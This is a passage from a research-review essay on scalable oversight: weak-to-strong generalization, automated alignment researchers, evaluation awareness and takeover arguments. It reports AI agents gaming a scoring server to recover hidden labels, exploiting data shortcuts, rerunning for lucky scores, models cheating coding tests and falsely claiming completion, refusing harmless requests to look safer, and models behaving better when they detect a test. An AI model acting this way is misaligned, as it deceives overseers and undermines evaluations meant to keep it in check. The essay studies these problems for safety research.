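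Burns and colleagues reduced this copying by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, including those that contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. This helps only if the student's own answers are better than its supervisor's. None of the team's methods worked in every setting.

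### Why the real problem may be harder

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. The first is that a future model trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, while the students had no similar practice imitating small models. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but a superhuman model might learn to give the answers its supervisors expect, as the human simulator does in the vault example.

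The pretraining data already contain human answers to many questions like those in the tests, so weak labels may only have to bring out answers that the student has seen before. Superhuman knowledge, however, might not appear in any text. As a partial check, the team had AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervise a newer model that had learned from images without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet, which suggests that weak supervision can sometimes bring out abilities that a model has never seen anyone demonstrate.

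Even the original experiment requires a reasonably good supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error, which depend mainly on the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to be well calibrated and accurate on new cases, and the student must not train for too long on the supervisor's labels.

A supervisor's accuracy may fall when it labels unfamiliar cases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested supervisors on populations that differed from their training data, and found that students rarely used their abilities as fully as they did without a shift. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to fix this by using the supervisor's activations to estimate which of its labels are correct.

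The relation between the cases and the weak labels can also change. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this supervision drift. In its biology example, models trained on one cell line worked moderately well on another, with correlations of about 0.4 between predictions and outcomes. They failed on data from a different time point in the experiment, where the correlation for one method was only 0.06. The paper presents this as a case study of the risk and does not claim that weak supervision generally fails this way.

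### From easy questions to hard ones

Even when labels are correct, people may be able to supply them only for easy questions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared models that learned from easy examples with models that learned from hard ones, and tested both on hard questions. Its measure resembles PGR, but its baseline is the same model without any examples. If that model scores 50 percent, and rises to 60 percent with hard examples and 58 percent with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80 percent of the gain from hard ones.

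Across questions in science, general knowledge and arithmetic, easy examples usually recovered between 70 and 100 percent of the improvement that hard examples gave. Llama 2 70B did about as well on college questions after seeing ten high-school questions in its prompt as after seeing ten college ones. Easy examples can work better than hard ones if people label them more accurately. Training on easy questions with 10 percent of the labels wrong gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions with 20 percent wrong.

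The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Training on eighth-grade science questions recovered 74 percent of the gain on college questions, and training on third-grade ones recovered 57 percent. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has. They warn that their results may not hold for questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones, because they needed correct answers to measure success. Some test questions may also have been in the models' pretraining data.

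Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less optimistic conclusion. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = σ(θ − β)

where θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. They divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one level, and tested it on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. As the gap widened, the benefit shrank, and the trained model sometimes did worse than it had with no training at all.

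The two studies disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. Most of the human measures that Hase and colleagues used, such as grade level, have little relation to which questions language models get wrong, so their hard questions may include many that are easy for models. But how hard a question is for people still matters for supervision, because it determines whether they can label it.

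The studies also make different comparisons. Suppose training on hard questions improves a model's score by 2 points and training on easy ones by 1.5. Easy training has then recovered 75 percent of the gain from hard training, even though it has hardly improved the score. This difference can explain the small benefits in the later study, but not the cases where training made the model worse.

The training method may explain some of those results. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on problems about small graphs and tested them on larger ones. Every method improved the results except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also got good results with a lighter form of fine-tuning on three of their four datasets. In the 2026 paper, transfer was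 harder when the same procedure appeared in a different representation than when the problem was larger. A developer who has tested a model only on harder versions of familiar questions may therefore miss a difference that hinders transfer more.

### Probes on models trained to give false answers

Oversight is hardest when a question is too difficult for people and the model's answer is false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a version of this case with known answers in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high.

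The team trained probes on Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. Because Alice's answers are correct, a probe could learn to detect either the truth or the answer the model was about to give. These two possibilities resemble the direct translator and the human simulator. The team can tell which one a probe learned by testing it on Bob's questions.

The probes mostly tracked the correct answer. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to match Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best method therefore recovered about 75 percent of the gap between those two scores.

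The share of the gap recovered varied widely between datasets, with 92 percent on review sentiment and 40 percent on science questions. PGR can exaggerate a small difference when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. On capital cities it was −1.03, but the floor and ceiling were 0.89 and 0.93, so AUROC fell only about 0.04 below the floor.

Probes on the middle layers usually matched the correct answers, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best one on familiar cases. A developer can apply this rule without knowing the target answers, but the evidence that it works comes from cases where the researchers knew them.

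The experiment shows that a probe trained on easy, truthful cases can identify the correct answer in harder, untruthful ones. But this may be a favourable case, because each model had to keep answering Alice correctly, so training favoured retaining the correct answer in a usable form. A model that gives false answers for other reasons might represent the truth differently.

### Nine AI agents search for a better method

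Since a computer can calculate a PGR, AI agents can use it to search for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind at Anthropic. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues got their worst results.

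Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the same problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, tries to correct the weak labels before the student learns from them:

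1. Ask the untrained student which answer it prefers, using several wordings and both orders of the answers.
2. Estimate how reliable each weak label is. The clues include the supervisor's confidence, how stable the student's preference is, and whether the two agree.
3. Combine the weak label with the student's preference, using Bayes' rule, into a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its new predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

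To test whether the agents' ideas worked elsewhere, the researchers applied two leading methods to judging solutions in mathematics and computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's untrained answers, which were much less accurate on code.

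The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which answers people found helpful. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute the small gain to the method's first step, where the untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way, because they had the model choose A or B immediately and did not try letting it reason first.

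Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it was the one that scored 0.78. The trial is therefore no evidence about how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would do in production. One failed attempt with one method says little about automated research in general, but it does show that a high PGR on two small models was not enough to predict success on a large one. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets they were found on, and work elsewhere only if those features are present.

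### How repeated scoring wears out an answer key

The agents did not have the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. An agent could therefore change one prediction, resubmit the whole set, and know the new answer was right if the PGR rose. Some agents used this method to recover the correct labels for the five predictions they were least sure of.

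Repeated scoring inflates results even if nobody tries to extract labels. Suppose 100 methods all have a true accuracy of 75 percent, and a researcher tests each on 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 78.4 percent by chance. With a supervisor at 60 percent and a ceiling of 80 percent, its PGR will appear to be 0.92 when it is really 0.75. Methods tested on the same questions tend to make some of the same errors, which reduces the effect. But an agent can also build on a lucky result. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one.

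Human researchers face the same problem. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their students against the correct labels many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of this process. They also found that, on the language tasks, using the correct labels to decide when to stop training raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end.

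Other shortcuts came from patterns in the data:

- In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the supervisor and choose that answer.
- In code, an agent could group the solutions by which language model had written them, then work out which groups contained more correct ones.
- An agent could also write tests for the code, run them and read off whether each solution worked.

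These shortcuts produce correct answers without using the weak supervisor or the student's knowledge. A method that relies on one can have a high PGR but would be useless for supervising a model on questions where that shortcut is unavailable.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the agents' cheating only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents saved their submissions for when they were most useful and used the same tricks. These tricks need few submissions, since recovering five labels takes only a handful and confirming a pattern in the data may take just one.

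Testing on less familiar questions did not reliably expose the shortcuts either. In mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test sets that were meant to be different, because the same patterns were present there. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns beforehand, but none of them predicted the tricks the agents found. They recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

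Anthropic says that the team detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. The team had also chosen the chat data for the main search because it was harder to exploit. The best method's success on mathematics is further evidence that its score did not come only from leaked labels, since labels from the chat test would not help there. That success is weaker evidence that the true PGR on the chat data was as high as 0.97.

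### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger experiment with better protection against these problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train models out of ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and complying with disguised harmful requests. They did not use weak labels. For each failure, five agents tried to improve a small open model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

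The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. If a model scores 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterward, the method has closed half the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 81 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 25 percent on another scores 45 percent. A method that brings no improvement on even one benchmark scores zero overall. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap by this measure, depending on the failure.

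The agents had to submit a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, which made it much harder to extract labels. A monitor checked each method's code for banned data before training, and another reviewed the agents' work afterward. The reviewer found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had run the same method again hoping for a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method.

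### Testing whether the gains were real

For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark secret from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten benchmarks, though some were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the secret benchmark used a new setting where the model had software tools. For power seeking, it used other games from a benchmark the agents had already been working on.

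The researchers then used the secret benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so its scores for the chosen methods were no longer unbiased. For an independent test they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the result. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length. The researchers had not used Petri to choose the methods, so this is better evidence than the original benchmark scores, each of which was the best of about 150 noisy results. It still depends on the judge, which was another Claude model.

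The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, which is evidence that they carry over between models. But the original models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, so this did not retest the jump to a production model, where transfer had failed in April.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. When agents tried to reduce prompt injection using only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on it. On two benchmarks they had not optimised for, the method closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9 percent on the other. Similarly, in a larger experiment on harmful requests, three teams each improved results on their own benchmark, but their winning methods had, on average, almost no effect on the others.

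Even with several benchmarks, a better score did not always mean better behaviour in the audits. On Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner to 2.1. Most of the improvement had come by the middle of the ranking. This resembles the curves for reward models, where the proxy score keeps rising after true quality has levelled off. But Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, which is too few to tell whether the gains had stopped or slowed.

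A method can also raise a model's safety score while weakening abilities the benchmarks don't measure. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But their samples were small, so a method could lower the score on one of these tests by roughly 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The researchers say the check rules out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss.

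In a separate experiment, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, using Petri to score their work. The highest-scoring attempt had a combined score of 48, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. They caught this easy way of looking safer because they had expected it and measured refusals separately. The best attempt that passed this check scored 22.

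Finally, Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours the agents tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is a much better result on a production-grade model than the 0.5 points in April, but the agents searched directly on the large model, so it does not show that methods found on small models carry over. The agents also used Petri to guide the search, so it was no longer an independent test. A new audit not used in the search would show how much of the improvement was specific to Petri. The study also leaves open whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

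## Using tested AI systems to judge the safety of the next generation

The automated researchers of 2026 worked toward scores that people had chosen. Some researchers hope to give AI agents much more of the work, eventually including the judgement of whether a new model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan of this kind, which goes one generation at a time:

1. Developers build a first research agent, Agent 0, and confirm that it is not scheming, which here means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
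2. Agent 0 and human researchers work out how to align Agent 1, a slightly more capable successor.
3. They combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2, and so on.

People do less of the research in each round. At first they choose the questions and decide what the results mean. Later they are more like a funding body that reviews the work it has paid for.

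The plan could fail because Agent 0 is scheming and sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align its successor. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that the plan could still fail with agents that have no hidden objective, because a safety assessment may contain a serious error that neither people nor agents notice.

Each round repeats the inference from known answers to unknown ones, so errors can accumulate. Suppose the plan takes ten rounds, and each assessment has a 95 percent chance of being sound, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. For a 95 percent chance that all ten are sound, each assessment would need about a 99.5 percent chance of being sound.

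The 60 percent figure may be too pessimistic. An unsound assessment can still reach the right conclusion, and if the ten assessments tend to be sound or unsound together, the chance that all ten are sound is higher than 60 percent. But the calculation assumes that later assessments are as reliable as the first, although they concern more capable agents and people understand less of the work behind them.

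### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The reliability of an assessment depends on the kind of work that goes into it. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

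Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could specify exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether one does. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light waves. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

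A safety assessment depends on fuzzy judgements, such as how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about the next agent. Even work that looks clear-cut can involve them. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, design the scenarios and interpret what the model does in them.

Recent models do seem to be better at crisp tasks. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), METR, an independent testing organisation, used 38 of the hardest software tasks it had available. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) describes the later model as a substantial step up on tasks with verifiable results. Scientists worked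 with Mythos 5.2 in an exercise described in its system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. The card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how original a minor variation on existing work was.

People make mistakes on fuzzy tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes in AI-generated research may be harder to spot:

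- Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss.
- Agents can make mistakes that people would not think to check for. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Some of the research may rely on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow.
- Agents that share weights and training data may repeat one another's mistakes.

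Agents may also start to invent the metrics that other research optimises. People devised the "performance gap recovered" metric and can argue about its faults. If an agent devises a replacement with a fault that nobody notices, all the work that optimises it will inherit the fault.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how many errors escape review in human and AI research. They cite high rates of visible misconduct. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. Researchers caught these cases, so the figures don't show how often a subtler error would get through.

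### Ten findings that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose Agent N and its human colleagues produce ten findings about whether Agent N+1 is safe. Each finding favours safety by 3 to 1, meaning it is three times as likely if the agent is safe as if it is unsafe. If the researchers start with even odds and the findings are independent, they can multiply the ratios to get odds of 3^10 to 1, or 59,049 to 1, that the agent is safe.

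Now suppose all ten findings rest on one assumption, such as a particular theory of why language models behave as they do. The assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false. If it is false, the findings are worthless, because an unsafe agent would produce them just as readily as a safe one. The odds are then

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/59,049) ≈ 10 to 1

The 0.1 is the chance that the assumption fails and lets an unsafe agent look safe. The other term is the chance that the assumption holds and an unsafe agent still produces all ten findings, relative to the chance that a safe agent produces them. That term is already tiny, so a thousand more findings of the same kind would leave the odds at about 10 to 1.

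Different kinds of evidence would help much more. If five of the findings depended on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently had a 10 percent chance of failing, the odds would be about 93 to 1.

Researchers may not know which assumptions their studies share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the agents are trained similarly, their reviewers may have similar biases, and whole fields use the same methods. How much the studies depend on each other can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible becomes doubtful at once. Relying on only a few key studies would simplify the calculation, but somebody, perhaps another agent, would have to choose them.

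Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an existing assessment of roughly this kind. It argues partly from experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones, and it includes a review of the assessment by Claude. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them undermine oversight without detection. Several later claims depend on this one because they rely on a lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little to find. If the first claim is wrong, all of those later claims become weaker, a possibility Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

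### Models that recognise a test

Another limitation given in the same report is that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, may be more common than Anthropic believes. If a model has this ability and acts on it, known-answer cases differ systematically from target cases, however realistic their content. Running more tests of the same kind does not fix this, since the model can recognise those too.

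In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, then asked each model several questions about where each transcript came from. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest.

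The mix of transcripts could explain part of this success, because chats made up 76 percent of the evaluations but only 56 percent of the real use. However, a model that labeled every chat a test and everything else real would have an AUROC of only about 0.60. The results also depend on which model generated the transcript. In one comparison, every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as most like real use. The team adjusted its scores to reduce this effect.

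The experiment shows what models can do when asked, but a model might not consider the question during ordinary work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks inside models instead of asking them, and reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a probe may pick up a difference that has no effect on what the model does.

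Evidence on behaviour is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only 5 of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 percent between the two settings. It also cites a 2026 study which found that models' explicit remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness researchers measured.

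Two reports from November 2026 suggest that the effect may be larger in newer models. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript for evaluation awareness. A high score meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of scores were high, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains that the card contains little information about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The figure also depends on the interpretability tools and the judge, and there is no independent answer key for checking the judge's verdicts on these transcripts.

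peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect directly. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In an environment that tempts models to cheat, it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. The same sentence changed Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. The comparison covers one environment, and telling a model that it is in a benchmark may have a different effect from letting it work this out for itself.

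Even so, the figures can illustrate how inaccurate a test could be. Suppose a model cheats 34 percent of the time when it thinks a task is real and 7 percent when it thinks the task is a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, researchers will measure a cheating rate of 9.7 percent, but the rate in real use will be 34 percent. Tests can also overstate bad behaviour, since a model may behave worse when it thinks its actions have no consequences.

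Evaluation awareness is an especially awkward problem for the generation-by-generation plan. Behavioural tests all rely on the assumption that a model acts in use as it does in tests, so they can all fail together. That assumption may become less safe with each generation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

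### The argument that it must work the first time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that the most important case would remain untested even if a model never recognised a test. In an online supplement to the book, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide the development of AI into two periods. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people's attempts to align it. After, it could do so if it preferred to. Their argument runs as follows:

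1. Researchers can safely learn from failed tests only Before.
2. The methods they develop have to work After.
3. The two periods differ in a way that matters, because only After does an AI have a real option of taking over.
4. Researchers cannot fully imitate that option Before, since an AI that falls for a fake opportunity is less capable than one that could create and understand a real one.

The methods must therefore work on their first real trial, when failure would be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. Someone might test a colleague, Bob, by making him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and can still remove him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

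They accept that a good enough theory of how an AI thinks could bridge the gap, because researchers could use it to predict what the AI would do with a real opportunity. But the theory would itself be untested in the conditions that matter. Newton's mechanics gave excellent predictions for two centuries, yet anyone who had used it to plan a journey close to the speed of light would have failed. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

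In statistical terms, these target cases have no counterpart among the tested cases, so reweighting the test results cannot represent them. The dispute is over how much researchers can learn about them from other evidence.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), agrees that nobody can safely run the decisive test, which would give an AI a real chance to take over. But he argues that this defeats empirical research only if such research can never predict unobserved cases. For example, he can be confident that an acquaintance won't stab him with a butcher's knife before he hands over the knife. This is a fair reply to someone who objects only that the case is untested. However, people have seen what many other humans do with knives, and nobody has seen what any AI does with a real chance to take over. Carlsmith also accepts that a very capable AI might interfere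 with the tests, which would be a specific reason to expect its behavior in testing to differ from its behavior when it could take over.

Another reply is that the change can happen in small steps. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Josh Clymer argues that no system has to align one vastly more capable than itself, because each generation aligns a slightly better successor and the effort available for oversight grows along with the systems being overseen. He begins with agents that people can trust with research tasks that would take an expert a year. Those agents might build one that can do two-year tasks, even though they can't do such tasks themselves. For instance, they could run many copies of themselves to check its work, or give it hard forecasting questions from the past with the answers hidden.

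The method relies on tasks that both generations can do, where the older agent can check the newer one, much as temperature scales can be checked against each other where they overlap. Clymer adds that the agents don't need to be trustworthy with unlimited power, because to take over, an agent would have to disobey instructions on a task much like those it trained on. That situation is closer to its training than being put in charge of an army and told to do as it likes.

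Commenters on Clymer's essay object that the first trustworthy research agent is most of what alignment researchers are trying to build. They point out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where people can at least check whether it altered the tests. Clymer answers that training an agent to follow instructions on familiar research tasks is much easier than making it safe in every situation. He accepts that such agents might scheme, but sees no reason to be confident that they will.

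Small steps make each difference in ability smaller, but other differences may still be large. One modest improvement could give an agent a realistic chance of success that it lacked before. This depends partly on what people have connected the agent to and how well they have secured it. Boaz Barak writes in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold beyond which the game is over.

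If there is no such threshold, people may learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* relies on this hope, proposing that developers prioritize safeguards that let them catch and correct a misaligned early system. In a mild example of such learning, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they are worried about systems that people no longer control.

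### Checking the research instead of the researcher

The plan would depend less on trusting each agent if people could check its work directly. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. A reader can judge a physics textbook by following its arguments, or by checking its authors' reputations and the review it went through. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one, but that reasoning would fail with a much cleverer suspect.

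Carlsmith is most optimistic about research whose results people can check by experiment or mathematics. If an agent reports that a training method makes a model less likely to deceive users in a certain test, others can repeat the training and the test, so they don't have to trust the agent completely. He is more doubtful about conceptual research, because people can do little to check it except think about the arguments, and he believes humanity's record there is much weaker. He proposes automating the checkable research first, then using it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest.

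One approach is to study how agents generalise from easy problems to harder ones, as Hase and colleagues did. Carlsmith notes that this does not work on an agent that deliberately misleads its examiners.

Bowkis and colleagues could accept much of this and still doubt the final assessment. Repeating an experiment shows whether a model deceives less in a test, but someone must still judge what the result implies about a more capable model in use. They also doubt that debate in its present form solves the problem, because existing methods do not specify how to combine uncertain answers to smaller questions when those answers may share an error. Carlsmith's case is therefore much stronger for the individual studies than for the assessment that combines them.

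### Redoing completed research

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to test agents on fuzzy research tasks whose answers are already known. It uses finished projects whose results appeared after an agent's training data ends, so that the agent cannot simply remember them. A test could work like this:

1. Collect the project's records up to some point, including drafts, meeting notes and code.
2. Ask the agent to continue, choosing what to try next and deciding what the results mean.
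3. Compare its choices and conclusions with what the original researchers eventually found.
4. Give the same records to people who do not know the outcome, as a baseline.

Older models would be useful here because more research has appeared since their training data ended. Researchers could train several of them on different kinds of easy tasks, then see which training best prepares them for the finished projects. They could also ask non-experts to solve the same problems with an agent's help, to learn which ways of reviewing its work lead to correct results.

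A test like this would address a gap in the earlier evidence by covering judgement as well as tasks that a program can score. It could show whether agents abandon bad ideas sooner than people do, or whether the conclusions they call 90 percent certain are right 90 percent of the time. If agents often misread finished research, developers would have good reason not to rely on them for safety assessments.

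Success would be harder to interpret. The records might contain hints, since the original team had already chosen a promising question. The test would include only projects that people managed to finish, so it may exclude the problems on which human judgement is worst. The answer key could also be wrong, as it would have been for a project on the aether completed in 1880. And an agent might recognise that the work is old and treat the exercise as a test.

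The number of projects also matters. By the rule of three, 30 independent projects without a serious error would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the error rate on similar projects is below about 10 percent. The chain of ten assessments needed an error rate of about 0.5 percent per step, and showing that would take around 600 projects without a serious error. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples to learn from, so most of the 600 would probably have to come from other sciences, where researchers could usually correct a mistaken conclusion with another experiment.
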